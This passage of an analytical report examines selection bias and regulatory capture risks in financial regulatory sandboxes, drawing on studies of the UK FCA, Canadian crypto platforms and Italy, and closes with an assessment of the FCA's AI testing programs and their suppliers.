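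Allcott also describes a case that is closer to officials choosing which firms to admit. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to treat hardening of the carotid artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and few previous deaths could take part. The operation proved relatively effective in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Later research showed that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and that drugs might have been the better choice for some patients. The entry conditions protected the patients in the trials, much as the FCA's readiness criterion protects customers, but they also made the operation look safer than it was elsewhere.

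Similar evidence exists about the people who take part. Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*, compared 483 drug trials with the health records of people in Wales who had the same diseases. They counted serious adverse events, which include any death or emergency hospital stay, whether or not a drug caused it. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that trial participants had fewer such events than expected for 18 of 21 diseases, although for six of the 18 the difference could have been due to chance. For the median disease, participants had 60% of the expected number.

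Participants had fewer other illnesses than patients in general, but this explained only part of the difference in the trials where Hanlon and colleagues could check it. The comparison shows that volunteers who meet a trial's entry conditions can be much less prone to harm than the people who will later use the product, though it does not show that the trials were wrong about the drugs. Customers recruited for a sandbox test may also be less prone to harm than later users, but nobody has made the same comparison for them.

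### Finding a hazard without knowing how common it is

A defender of sandboxes could accept all of this and reply that a test can reveal that a problem exists without estimating how often it occurs, and that one genuine case is enough, however unusual the firm.

The FCA's early tests support this reply. By working with firms that used digital currencies, officials learned that uncertain transfer times and a lack of exchanges could make a payment service impractical. They also learned that connecting an app to several banks' systems could take longer than a whole test, even for experienced firms. Neither finding depends on how typical the firms were. The FCA's preference for unusual products probably helps here, since those products are the most likely to reveal something new.

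Small tests reliably find only fairly common problems. If a fault harms one customer in 100, a test with 300 customers has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The chance falls to 26% for a fault that harms one in 1,000 and to 3% for one in 10,000. Selection also hides any problem that occurs only at badly run firms if those firms don't apply. An adviser who corrects every mistake may hide one that would matter later.

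Officials also have to recognise a hazard when they see it. In Sarro's study of Canadian crypto platforms, regulators tended to act on risks that resembled those they knew from traditional securities markets. They acted on other risks only after customers had suffered serious harm and the public had noticed. The study covers one country and one volatile industry, but it weakens the claim that close contact with new products reliably gives regulators early warning.

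If a test confirms even one case of software recommending an unaffordable loan, the regulator has a good reason to look for the same fault at other firms, and perhaps to require a check for it. One case doesn't show whether the check is worth its cost across the market, because that depends on how often the fault occurs. A test that finds no such case is a poor reason to remove an existing check, especially if advisers were correcting the software throughout the test.

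A biased rate can still be useful if officials know the direction of the bias. If they are confident that only careful firms took part, and those firms harmed 2.4% of their customers, the rate across the market is probably at least that high. Officials could then justify a stricter rule without knowing the exact figure. To justify a looser one, they would need evidence from firms that did not take part, such as complaints data or inspections of products chosen at random.

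## How working closely with firms can influence a regulator

Officials who know that their sandbox results are skewed can look for better evidence elsewhere, but those who have been captured after months of work with a few firms may see no need to. Ponce Sole's (2026) article on Spain's testing programs still lists capture among the risks of working closely with firms, a decade after regulators began running sandboxes.

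Working closely with firms could influence a regulator in several ways. Officials may depend on firms for information, or come to feel responsible for the firms they chose for the program. Their managers may set targets for the number of firms helped. Officials and founders who talk every week may become friendly, and some officials may hope to work in the industry later. Each of these would leave different evidence, but that evidence is hard to interpret without a standard for what counts as capture.

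### What a critic would have to show

In the book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss proposed a demanding standard. According to a review of the book by Wallach, they noted that most people who allege capture make no rigorous attempt to establish what caused it. They define capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what the industry wants, through the industry's own "intent and action". A critic therefore has to show four things:

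- what the public interest required
- that the regulator's decisions moved away from it, and did so more than once
- that they moved towards what the industry wanted
- that the industry tried to bring this about, and that its efforts worked

The public interest is hard to identify. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking it from the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This gives no simple answer in the UK, because the FCA has to promote competition as well as protect consumers. A lighter requirement for a start-up may promote competition but weaken consumer protection.

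Engstrom (2013) points out that a claim of capture also depends on what the policy would have been without the industry's influence. For a sandbox, that is the rule officials would have written if they had studied the same product without working alongside its maker. Nobody can observe that rule, but officials who took no part in the test might give some idea of it.

The fourth condition excludes much of what critics dislike about sandboxes. If a minister demands leniency towards start-ups, for example, that leniency counts as capture only if the industry was behind the demand. The condition is also hard to apply to cognitive capture, since a firm that answers officials' questions honestly may change their outlook without trying to. Most firms do try to persuade their regulator, though, so intent is usually easier to show than effect.

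Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, uses data from 41 US Food and Drug Administration rules and guidance documents to argue that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they did not get what they wanted from it. This is a reason for caution about the evidence on sandboxes, much of which comes from interviews with firms. Rejected applicants may exaggerate the regulator's closeness to the firms it chose, and the chosen firms have a strong incentive to play it down.

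### Relying on firms for information

Officials who depend on firms for information risk cognitive capture. Allen argues that the risk is greater if they don't also consult independent researchers and consumer groups. Captured officials' reasoning would closely follow the firms' submissions. They would miss risks that firms had no reason to mention, and outside criticism would rarely change their minds.

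The most detailed account of these conversations is Fahy's *Regulatory sandboxes and innovation in practice* (2022), a draft dissertation chapter about the FCA. She analysed every FCA publication that mentioned the sandbox and collected 32 questionnaires. She also used 21 interviews with managers, apparently the same ones as in her study of why firms apply, so the two studies are not independent.

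Fahy found that firms did much of the legal work. The FCA sets fairly general principles and expects each firm to work out how its product will meet them. In the sandbox, a firm proposed an interpretation and walked officials through the technology. Officials usually offered broad guidance rather than a definite answer, and the firm had to decide whether this meant it could go ahead or should think again. Most of this happened before the test, while the two sides were settling the firm's authorisation and testing plan. One manager had to write the plan, the test cases and a register of risks for a product with no precedent.

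In Fahy's view, the firm and the regulator were creating detailed compliance standards for the product, rather than discovering standards that already existed. Sociologists call this legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law governs help define what obeying it means. Fahy considers it a real capture risk. She cites the law professor Cristie Ford, who argues that regulators contributed to the 2008 financial crisis by letting firms work out the detailed rules for their own new products.

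This influence seems to have had limits. In the same interviews, managers said that the FCA rarely compromised on rules and that trying to change them was futile. Several found the sandbox no faster or easier than ordinary authorisation. The firms therefore influenced how rules applied to their products rather than the rules themselves, which can still matter a great deal. For example, if a rule requires "adequate" checks on automated advice, the firm that first drafts a definition of "adequate" has an advantage.

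Some of the managers thought the FCA was too close to established companies. They complained that officials expected them to give customers all their documents on paper, which ruled out fully digital products. They said that no law required this and that the practice had developed because it suited established companies. Fahy compares the practice to Stigler's theory that incumbents use regulation to keep out competitors. If she is right, a sandbox that gave newcomers more influence might weaken an older form of capture. But the evidence is the newcomers' own complaint, and some customers may have preferred paper.

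*Exploring how social interactions influence regulators and innovators* (Alaassar, Mention and Aas, 2020) covered more countries in less depth. Between November 2018 and September 2019, the researchers interviewed six regulators, nine sandbox firms and one specialist from an observer organisation, in 11 jurisdictions. They approached 87 participants to find the nine firms, and the regulators generally proposed which of their staff to interview. The interviews can show what sometimes happens in sandboxes, but not how often.

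One of their interviewees gave an unusually direct account of influence on legislation. His payments firm had developed an electronic identity check that did not fit Japan's rules. The authorities decided to create a sandbox to test it, which required a new law. He said they consulted the firm several times while drafting it. This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, since the firm wanted a legal change, worked for it and got it. But a law that permits a test is not obviously against the public interest, and one firm's story does not establish a repeated pattern.

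The regulators in the study had other sources of information too. One in the Middle East and North Africa said companies had a say in designing a new regime, but officials also compared it with other regulators' rules. Officials at a European regulator learned what blockchain could not yet do by running experiments with a technical university. The university's help was close to the independent expertise that Allen recommends.

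Italy's government-wide sandbox, Sperimentazione Italia, gives firms a more formal way to influence the rules. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Ranchordas and Vinci (2024) explain that applicants must list the rules that hinder them and propose a temporary exemption. Officials have 30 days to assess the request and another 30 to decide, which probably leaves little time to seek other opinions. If the test goes well, ministries can propose changing the rules permanently.

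When Ranchordas and Vinci wrote, the program had admitted only two projects: driverless buses on about 5 kilometres of road in Turin, and delivery robots in part of Milan. The government had not published the measures authorising them, so outsiders could not compare what the firms had asked for with what they got. Ranchordas and Vinci argue that this secrecy makes capture more likely, and it certainly makes capture harder to detect. However, they present capture only as a risk, and the Italian evidence supports no stronger claim, because they don't identify any decision that harmed the public and two projects are too few to show that regulation repeatedly moved in the industry's favour.

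Ranchordas and Vinci also distinguish strong capture, which defeats the public purpose of a regulation, from weak capture, which may be a compromise that still serves the public. The formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality* helps explain why a regulator might tolerate weak capture. In the model, an industry can pull an official's preferences towards its own, and some of its efforts to do so also produce useful information. The prospect of influence gives the industry a reason to produce more of that information, so making officials immune to influence is not always best.

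A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between information and influence. Officials must decide what share of automated advice a human should check. The right figure is either 20% or 60%, depending on how often the software makes mistakes, but they don't know which. If they choose 40%, they will be wrong by 20 points either way. Now suppose a firm gives them data showing which figure is right, but working with the firm also leads them to set the figure 5 points too low. If errors in both directions are equally harmful, they still make a better decision than if they had chosen 40% without the data. They would make a worse one if the firm's influence moved them by more than 20 points. If they could get the same data from complaints or a university, they could avoid the trade-off.

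### A stake in the firms officials chose

Allen argues that a sandbox creates a very unusual relationship, in which the regulator chooses a firm, helps it and becomes partly responsible for its success, instead of supervising whichever firms are in the market. She fears that the regulator then becomes a "cheerleader" for the firm, a term she takes from the law professor Deirdre Ahern, and acts less as an agent of the public. Officials who publicly chose a firm will be embarrassed if it fails, so this can happen even without friendship or hope of reward.

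A regulator could check for this fairly easily by giving test results, without the firms' names, to officials who had no part in selecting the firms. If the officials who chose the firms consistently judged the same results more favourably, that would be good evidence that they had a stake in the outcome. Other signs would be a reluctance to end tests that were going badly or to publish failures.

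Fahy found that FCA officials spoke up for firms. They introduced participants to banks, insurers and investors, and sometimes reassured a hesitant partner that the FCA considered a test acceptable. One manager said he had "dragged" an insurer to the FCA, which told the insurer it had to go ahead. Other firms said the FCA helped arrange partnerships but didn't force anyone into them. Either way, an official who has vouched for a product has more to lose if it later harms customers.

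One possible result of working closely with firms is what critics call "riskwashing", in which a superficial assessment makes a product look safer than it is. Fahy saw no sign that the FCA assessed risks less thoroughly in the sandbox than elsewhere, and most firms found the process demanding. But admission to the sandbox alone sometimes reassured investors and partners before any test had begun. She concluded that her evidence could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

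Alaassar and colleagues report that an official benefited from a firm's success. The payments firm that had worked with the Japanese authorities said its case manager in another sandbox was promoted after their successful test, and then started projects with other blockchain start-ups. Promoting someone who has run a difficult project well is normal. It becomes a problem if a test counts as successful only when the firm reaches the market, since an official who finds a serious fault and stops a test has also done the job well.

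The study also contains evidence against cheerleading by regulators. At one Asian payments firm, regulators audited compliance during the test and found several gaps that the firm had to fix before it could get a full licence. An insurance firm said its regulator was watching closely to see whether the firm could deliver what it had promised. The audit is the stronger evidence, because a regulator that was promoting a firm would still want to know whether the firm was on schedule.

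Officials can also be enthusiastic about a project before they have any contact with a firm. The audited payments firm said its regulator had wanted fewer money-transfer branches because of fraud and robbery, and was eager for the firm to build an alternative. This gave the regulator a stake in the project's success. But if the firm's account is accurate, the regulator was pursuing its own aim, so the case doesn't meet the fourth part of Carpenter and Moss's standard.

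### Targets that count firms

A regulator may reward staff for the number of firms they help, because firms are easier to count than harms prevented. A manager at a European lending firm told Alaassar and colleagues that the regulator's performance indicators seemed to depend on "how many companies can get through". He believed that officials had accepted his firm because its use of machine learning was new, and that they wanted a list of such achievements for a press release.

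This is one manager's impression of a regulator's internal targets. Staff appraisals and business plans would be better evidence. If a target was affecting decisions, admissions might rise towards the end of each reporting year, or weak projects might continue so that they counted as completed tests.

The FCA's published record is mixed. Its early "indicators of success" measured how well the firms were doing, as a critic would expect, but published indicators aren't necessarily staff targets. The FCA also accepted only 4 of 43 applications in 2023/24, which would be odd if staff had been rewarded simply for admitting firms.

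Targets for the number of firms supported could lower admission standards even without pressure from industry. A team that must support 20 firms a year but gets only 17 good applicants has a reason to admit three weaker ones. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would be poor management rather than capture, unless firms had lobbied for the target. It would also need a different remedy, since banning private meetings would not remove the incentive to admit weaker firms.

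### Regular contact and friendly relations

The amount of contact varies a lot. Some of the regulators described by Alaassar and colleagues contacted firms every week, while one firm testing a cryptocurrency fund heard from its regulator once a quarter. Another firm sent a short report twice a month and had a 30-minute call every two weeks. The calls became monthly when there was little to discuss.

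Contact often continued after the test, in one case for more than two years. One former participant had unofficial calls with its regulator every two months and could ask for introductions to regulators abroad. This might give the firm lasting access that its rivals lack. But regulators had a supervisory reason to stay in touch. One explained that a firm leaving the sandbox is suddenly free of limits on its customers and transactions, so officials want to see how it copes with growth.

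Firms that had more frequent and direct contact with the regulator described the relationship more positively. Contact may build goodwill, but regulators may also talk more often to firms they already get on with. The comparison also measures firms' feelings, while capture depends on officials' decisions. A better test would compare how officials handled similar problems at different firms, to see whether they were more forgiving towards the firms they met most often.

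Fahy found that managers trusted the FCA's innovation staff to be open to new ideas but saw enforcement officers and other staff as much more sceptical. Some former participants were nervous about going back to the FCA with a new product. Warm relations with case officers might explain the contrast, although people who like new technology may also choose to work in an innovation team. Whatever the cause, the division could limit capture, because a friendly case officer has less influence if sceptical colleagues make the later decisions.

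Some managers also told Fahy that more junior staff had replaced the senior, experienced officials who ran the early cohorts. This could make capture more or less likely. Junior officials have less authority to grant a firm what it wants, but they know less law and may have to rely more on the firm's explanation.

### Officials who leave for industry

Ranchordas and Vinci warn that close collaboration can create a "revolving door", in which officials move into industry and back, but they offer no data on such moves. An official who hopes to work for a firm in the sandbox may treat it leniently. Job moves leave a record, so this route to influence should be easier to study than the others.

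Counting departures alone would be misleading, because officials who understand financial technology often find jobs in the industry whether or not they have worked in a sandbox. A researcher would need to know which firms each former case officer handled and where the officer worked next, along with the same information for officials who supervise similar firms outside the sandbox.

Suppose that eight case officers left a regulator for financial technology firms, and that each had handled 10 of the 500 such firms that were hiring. If they had chosen among those 500 at random, each would have had a 2% chance of joining a firm they had handled. The chance of two or more doing so would have been only about 1%, so even two such moves would suggest that the choices weren't random.

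An official taking a job at a firm they had dealt with wouldn't prove that they had done the firm a favour. People often hire someone whose work they know, and a strict but competent official may impress a firm. A researcher would therefore have to look at decisions made before the official left. If case officers had granted more generous terms to the firms they later joined than to comparable firms, the suspicion of favouritism would be much stronger.

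Neither Fahy nor Alaassar and colleagues followed officials' careers in this way. The case manager who won promotion apparently stayed with the regulator, so that example illustrates ambition inside the organisation rather than a revolving door.

### Tailored terms in Canada

Canada's supervision of crypto trading platforms comes closer than the other cases to a lasting shift in regulation. In *Sandbox Fictions*, a summary of his longer study, Sarro (2025) describes how securities regulators adapted their existing power to waive or modify rules for individual firms. When he wrote, 19 platforms were still operating under individual waivers, long after they had formally left the sandbox. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation.

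Regulators didn't always hold platforms to the terms of their waivers either. In 2023 and 2024, they tolerated trading in stablecoins even though their public statements had suggested that this breached the waivers. An outsider reading a waiver could not be sure which terms the regulators expected the platform to follow. This uneven enforcement, together with officials' tendency to act on unfamiliar risks only after customers had suffered serious harm, is a plausible case of regulation drifting away from its purpose.

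But Sarro also found that the regulators had reduced the most serious risk to customers, that a platform's managers would steal their assets or fail to keep them safe. Customers had suffered badly from such failures when the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX collapsed in 2019 and the international exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Protecting customers' assets costs platforms money, so a regulator that only wanted to please platforms would have been unlikely to require it.

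The Canadian case meets some of the conditions in Carpenter and Moss's standard better than others. The public interest is fairly clear, since securities regulators exist partly to protect investors. The individual terms lasted for years and applied to many firms, so this was more than a single lapse. The terms favored the industry only in part, because platforms gained from the tolerance of stablecoins but not from the stricter protection of customers' assets.

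The argument for capture is weakest on causation. Officials may have acted late because they were looking for risks they already knew, without any pressure from the platforms. Regulators may also have kept the waivers because they didn't want to write permanent rules for a volatile market. To show capture, a critic would have to compare what each platform asked for with what it got, and check whether the unexplained differences followed lobbying or real differences in risk.

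It is also unclear what would have happened without the sandbox. Platforms entered it because broad prohibitions already covered their activities. Regulators might have enforced those prohibitions and protected customers better, or the same customers might have used foreign platforms that no Canadian authority supervised. Sarro cautiously concludes, in a passage Allen quotes, that the Canadian experience gives "at least some weight" to the concern that sandboxes might put innovators ahead of consumers.

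Sarro suggests that regulators treat a sandbox as a place to test new ways of achieving their ordinary goals, rather than giving it a separate goal of promoting innovation, which may conflict with consumer protection. This approach would also give managers less reason to measure success by the number of firms helped.

### Whether the influence runs the other way

Unlike critics such as Allen, Fahy describes the FCA's sandbox as an active intervention that brings new firms into the supervised market. Some firms expected a space free of rules and quickly learned that they still needed authorisation. More than half of the managers she interviewed said they ran their tests more to find out whether the product could comply with the law than whether the technology worked.

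The questionnaire supports this. A third of respondents said they wanted to apply to make sure they were compliant, twice as many as wanted cheaper, easier or quicker authorisation. It is less reassuring that a third of respondents wanted to help the FCA improve the regulation of products like theirs, which could mean anything from sharing technical knowledge to asking for a convenient rule.

Officials also changed what firms planned to sell. Several firms simplified complicated products after learning which legal requirements those products would trigger. One founder described his product wrongly in his application and later realised that the FCA would have refused to deal with a product that matched the description. These conversations took place before launch, so officials could influence a product before it broke any rule or harmed any customer.

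Redesigning a product to avoid a requirement is not always good for customers, however. Customers are probably safer if the firm drops a risky feature, but if it changes only the product's legal form, it may escape a rule meant to protect them. Fahy's interviews show that officials and firms discussed such changes, but not which kind was more common.

Her study also provides little evidence of how officials' views changed, because she interviewed firms and used published documents for the FCA's side. Several managers said their tests had informed the FCA's position on a technology, and the FCA has called earlier experiments "invaluable" to its work on cryptoassets. These statements show that sandbox firms had some influence on policy, but not that the policy became worse for the public. The UK evidence therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, though firms' central role in interpreting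 the rules creates an opportunity for capture.

Fahy and the critics could both be right, since a firm that comes under supervision can also help to weaken it. Enforcement would be a good way to test their claims. If the sandbox brings firms into ordinary supervision, the FCA should treat former participants that break the rules like any other firm.

Counting penalties would not be enough to show whether the FCA treats former participants leniently. The FCA had accepted 172 firms by the end of 2023. If it took formal action against 1% of comparable firms over several years and treated former participants the same way, it would typically act against one or two of them, but there would be an 18% chance that it acted against none. Officials also know more about firms they have worked with and may discover more of their breaches, so equal penalty rates could hide lenient treatment. A better test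 would compare how quickly the FCA acted, and how severe the penalties were, for similar breaches by former participants and other firms.

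## AI testing by financial and data protection regulators

The FCA runs two programs specifically for AI, both separate from its original sandbox, and they admit very different firms. In the Supercharged Sandbox, firms experiment with computing power, software and data that the FCA and its suppliers provide. In AI Live Testing, firms use AI systems with real customers while the FCA and a technical contractor advise them. Because both programs are new, outsiders can learn a fair amount about which firms were admitted but very little about what the tests found or how they affected policy.

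### Experimenting and deploying

When the FCA announced the Supercharged Sandbox in June 2025, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said it would help firms that want to test AI ideas but "lack the capabilities to do so". According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* page, participants work in a secure cloud environment for several months and then present their work at a showcase. They get graphics processors (the chips that run most large AI models), mentors and synthetic datasets, which imitate financial records without describing real customers.

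AI Live Testing is for firms that plan to deploy a system within a few months. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, from January 2026, divide participation into three phases. The firm first discusses the system and its risks with FCA specialists and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. They then examine how the firm plans to test and monitor the system. Finally, the firm runs the system in the live market, usually for about six months, and evaluates the findings with the FCA. The FCA may offer individual guidance or modify a rule for the firm, but it does not audit or certify the system.

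A bank building a chatbot to answer questions about savings could use the Supercharged Sandbox to check whether the chatbot gives correct answers about imaginary customers. In AI Live Testing, it could find out whether real customers misunderstand those answers and put their money in the wrong account. Only AI Live Testing can produce direct evidence of harm, so having unusual firms matters more in that program.

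### Who got a place

The FCA has chosen two cohorts for each program. It does not publish the firms' sizes, so the last column of the table is a rough count of well-known banks, building societies, insurers and credit-data companies among the firms it has named.

| Program and cohort | Applications | Admitted | Rate | Large firms among those named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercharged Sandbox 1 (from autumn 2025) | 132 | 22 | 17% | 3 of 23 |
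| Supercharged Sandbox 2 (from July 2026) | 199 | 21 | 11% | 1 of 19 |
| AI Live Testing 1 (from October 2025) | 52 | At least 7 | At least 13% | 4 of 7 |
| AI Live Testing 2 (from April 2026) | Not stated | 8 | Unknown | 4 of 8 |

The FCA listed 23 firms in the first Supercharged Sandbox cohort on its AI Lab page but now gives the total as 22, perhaps because one withdrew. The three large firms were Virgin Money, Shawbrook and Principality Building Society. Most of the others were specialists, such as Napier AI, which makes software for detecting financial crime, and the savings app Chip. The FCA has named 19 of the 21 organisations in the second cohort, including the insurer and pension provider Scottish Widows, the payments company TrueLayer, the debt charity Money Advice Trust, and Ubyx, which is "partnering with Amazon".

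The first AI Live Testing cohort included NatWest, Santander, Monzo, Scottish Widows, the lender Gain Credit, the home insurance business Homeprotect, and Snorkl. For the second, the FCA (2026) chose Barclays, UBS, Experian, Lloyds Banking Group (through its subsidiary Scottish Widows), GoCardless, Coadjute, Aereve, and Palindrome. Barclays, UBS, Experian, and Lloyds are large firms, and GoCardless, an established payments company, could reasonably count as large too, which would make five of the eight.

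The Supercharged Sandbox became harder to enter because applications rose by 51% while the number of places stayed almost the same. Applications for the second cohort closed on 1 June 2026, and the FCA told firms the outcome on 26 June. Unless officials started before the deadline, they had to review about ten applications per working day. Reviewers in a hurry tend to rely on how clearly an application is written, which helps firms with experienced staff, although the officials may well have made good decisions.

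The FCA publishes the questions it uses to assess applications. They cover relevance, innovation, readiness, likely impact and need for support, much like the criteria for the original sandbox. They include whether the solution is "genuinely innovative or materially differentiated" and whether AI plays a substantive role in it. As with the original sandbox, the FCA does not state how much weight each question carries.

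### Why AI Live Testing has more large firms

Large firms took eight of the 15 named places in AI Live Testing (53%), but only four of the 42 in the Supercharged Sandbox (10%). The same regulator chose both groups within a year, so a general preference for large firms is unlikely to explain the difference. The purpose of each program probably matters more. A bank has less need of the Sandbox because it can usually buy its own computing power, and a start-up with an early idea has nothing to deploy in Live Testing.

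Large firms may still have had an advantage within AI Live Testing. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, lists 52 applications to the first cohort, including 17 from compliance technology, 14 from investment advice, two from digital banking and one from retail and corporate banking.

These categories can't be used to calculate a success rate for banks. Applicants chose their own sector based on what the AI was for, and only one application is listed under retail and corporate banking, so at least one of NatWest and Santander must be counted elsewhere. Even so, for large firms to have succeeded only at the average rate, they would have had to submit about 30 of the 52 applications. Only 21 applications fell outside compliance technology and investment advice, so at least nine of the 30 would have had to come from those two categories, where many applicants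 were probably small specialists.

Large firms therefore probably had a better chance of admission than small ones. If 12 of the applicants were large, for example, the FCA admitted a third of them and 7.5% of the rest. A random draw of seven firms would include four or more of the 12 only about 4% of the time.

The terms of reference give officials legitimate reasons to choose large firms, so choosing them would not be evidence of favouritism. If a system involves regulated activities, the FCA expects the firm to be authorised for them already. The firm must also have a well-developed system, have done some testing and be able to show how it would measure risks in the live market. Banks meet these conditions more easily than start-ups.

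The selection panel also considers whether each cohort is "broadly representative of financial markets" and includes both small and large firms. This gives it a reason to reserve places for banks, which serve most of the market's customers, but doing so may be unfair to individual applicants. For example, if seven start-ups submit good applications and one bank submits an average one, admitting the bank may make the cohort more representative but exclude a better applicant.

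Scottish Widows has been in three of the four cohorts: both rounds of AI Live Testing and the second round of the Supercharged Sandbox. By contrast, few firms return to the original sandbox or the FCA's advice service. The FCA may have wanted a pension provider each time, or Scottish Widows may have brought three good and quite different systems. But its place in the Supercharged Sandbox is hard to reconcile with Rusu's aim of helping firms that lack the capability to experiment, since its parent is one of the UK's largest banks. Scottish Widows may have needed the synthetic data rather than the computing power.

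A few firms had also given feedback on the plans for AI Live Testing before they applied. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) names 34 of the 67 organisations that responded to its consultation. Of those named, NatWest and Palindrome later got places in AI Live Testing, and Chip got one in the Supercharged Sandbox. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because firms that care enough to answer a consultation are also more likely to apply, and most of the named respondents do not appear in any cohort.

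### A representative cohort can still be unusually careful

The FCA's aim of a representative cohort improves on choosing the best applications regardless of where they come from. It mentioned this aim in September 2025, when it said it might exceed its target of five to ten firms per cohort to cover more of the sector. But a cohort of eight firms has at most one or two from each part of the market, so a problem at the only insurer could be specific to that firm or common among insurers.

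Size and sector are easier to balance than how carefully firms manage risk. The FCA requires applicants to have identified the risks of their system, to have tested it before deployment and to be willing to work openly with the regulator. A firm that launches a chatbot without testing it would fail all three requirements, whether it is a bank or a start-up. The FCA could therefore assemble a cohort that matches the market in size and sector and still see fewer failures than will occur in the market. In Allcott's energy study, adjusting for recorded traits did not remove the bias in the early trials, so adjusting for size and sector may not remove it here.

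Experts outside the FCA noted in the consultation that a model's behaviour can drift from what earlier tests showed as customers and markets change. A few pointed out that firms increasingly link several AI systems, so testing each one separately misses faults in how they interact. A six-month test may end before either problem appears. Some respondents suggested monitoring systems long after deployment and sending anonymised results to an incident database run by the FCA. If every firm that used AI had to contribute, the database would also cover firms that would never volunteer for a test.

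### What Nvidia and Anthropic supply and gain

Suppliers have a larger role in these programs than in the original sandbox. The chipmaker Nvidia provides computing infrastructure and software to both Supercharged Sandbox cohorts. Anthropic gives the second cohort access to its AI model Claude, including Claude Cowork and the programming tool Claude Code. The FCA said this would help speed up firms' development work.

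The most obvious gain for a supplier is future customers, because a start-up that spends months building a product around one company's tools will have to redo some of the work to switch to another's. The supplier also gets publicity from working with a respected regulator, a benefit similar to the certification effect for admitted firms. Nvidia's head of financial technology for the region used the launch announcement to promote its "full stack accelerated computing platform".

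Suppliers also have an interest in how the FCA interprets its rules. In the consultation, respondents complained that outside AI suppliers were sometimes unable or unwilling to explain how their models worked, where the models made mistakes or what biases the training data contained. A few wanted AI Live Testing to examine what a bank must do when a supplier won't disclose enough. If the FCA expects banks to obtain detailed information, suppliers will have to provide it or lose sales. If it accepts less detail, banks and their customers bear more of the risk.

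A critic could look for influence in the FCA's decisions on that question. Accepting a supplier's help is not enough to show influence. Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic needs a financial licence to supply these tools, and the FCA may simply have wanted technology it could not otherwise offer. But a regulator that relies on a company for its program might be reluctant to criticise the company's products, especially if replacing them would be expensive.

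The FCA does not explain in its announcements how it chose either company, whether it considered competitors, or whether it pays the two companies. The announcements also set no limits on what a supplier may learn from participants' work. The FCA states that participation "does not indicate FCA approval, endorsement, or authorisation of a product or service", but it is unclear whether this also covers the suppliers' products. Publishing the terms of each arrangement would answer most of these questions without revealing anything about the participants.

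Shared tools also affect what the tests can show. If most of the 21 organisations build on the same model, their tests will share any hidden fault in it. Participants may also use other models, and the shared platform could make problems easier to compare. But a cohort that mainly uses one company's model would reveal little about how risks differ between models.

### The contractors that run the programs

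The FCA published much more about how it chose its other two suppliers. NayaOne, a small UK company, provides the digital testing environment on which the Supercharged Sandbox is built. Its contract with the FCA is worth £1,023,660 over three years, with two optional one-year extensions at £323,200 each.

The FCA chose Advai for AI Live Testing through an open competition, according to its award notice. It received 14 tenders and assessed seven in the final stage. The FCA signed the contract, worth £280,560 before tax, on 22 September 2025. It recorded that it had prepared a conflicts of interest assessment, but the notice does not include the findings.

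Advai was among the organisations that answered the spring consultation. The FCA stated in its tender documents for *AI Live Testing Support* that it had held no market engagement before the tender because of its timetable. Any of the other bidders could have answered the public consultation, unlike a private meeting with buyers. The open competition is a better safeguard than anything the FCA has published about Nvidia or Anthropic.

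Advai's work still creates a possible conflict. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Support* (2025) tender notice, the contractor helps identify risks and explore ways to test for them, and contributes to publications about the program. Advai's business is testing AI systems, so it could gain customers if the FCA came to regard extensive outside testing as good practice. This would raise standards, but firms might pay for tests that do little for their customers.

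The FCA shares all information from applicants and participants with Advai, including information from firms it rejects. Advai's staff have signed confidentiality agreements and use FCA laptops and email accounts. These measures should protect firms' secrets, but they do little to address the concern that a company with a commercial interest in testing helps the regulator decide what adequate testing means.

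The FCA has an understandable reason to hire such help. Ponce Solé (2026), in *Análisis jurídico de los entornos de pruebas regulatorios (sandboxes) existentes en España*, calls technical dependence the "Achilles heel" of modern regulators, which often pay less than the industry and struggle to recruit and keep specialists. An outside contractor can make officials less dependent on what a bank tells them about its own system, but more dependent on the contractor. Officials would need enough expertise of their own to notice when the bank or the contractor was wrong.

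### From a few firms to advice for the market

The FCA openly hopes that AI Live Testing will influence its thinking. In *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026), the FCA says it wants to turn general principles into safe outcomes for customers, and that it can do this only by working with firms "to establish a consensus on the way forward". On its AI Lab page, it offers participants "a chance to shape best practice".

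The FCA needs firms' knowledge of their systems, but a consensus between the regulator and 15 firms may not be good for people outside the discussion, such as customers whom an AI system wrongly refuses credit. Cognitive capture could arise in the same way as in Fahy's account of the original sandbox, where firms proposed how a general rule should apply to their products. The effect could be wider here because the FCA has decided not to write new rules specifically for AI, so what counts as complying with the existing rules will depend heavily on its advice.

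Neither program can have caused that decision. By the time the FCA launched the Supercharged Sandbox, before any firm had joined, it had already told the Prime Minister that it would avoid additional AI rules. It made this commitment in response to a letter from the Prime Minister, which suggests that the government's wish for growth mattered more than lobbying by participants. Industry may have influenced the government, but showing that would require different evidence.

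*AI in financial services*, which the FCA published in October 2026, is the first advice for the whole market. It gives examples of good and poor practice from both AI programs, from supervision and from wider contact with industry. Including supervision is reassuring because supervisors also see firms that never volunteered for a test. A critic would want to know the source of each example, and whether any of the poor practice came from participants.

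The FCA published this advice before its evaluation of AI Live Testing, which it first promised for late 2026 and now plans for the first quarter of 2027, according to its *FS25/5* page. Outsiders cannot yet check the advice against the test results, though giving it early may be sensible when firms are already deploying AI. The FCA will also conduct the evaluation itself, and it may want to make the program permanent. The evaluation would be much easier to judge if the FCA published the number of customers, the errors that firms found and the tests that ended early.

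Firms responding to the consultation repeatedly asked the FCA to publicise success stories, including anonymous case studies. If it published only those, the record would be one-sided. A few firms more usefully suggested giving companies some regulatory protection if they share their findings, including failures. This would probably reveal more failures, but customers could lose out if the protection also covered carelessness.

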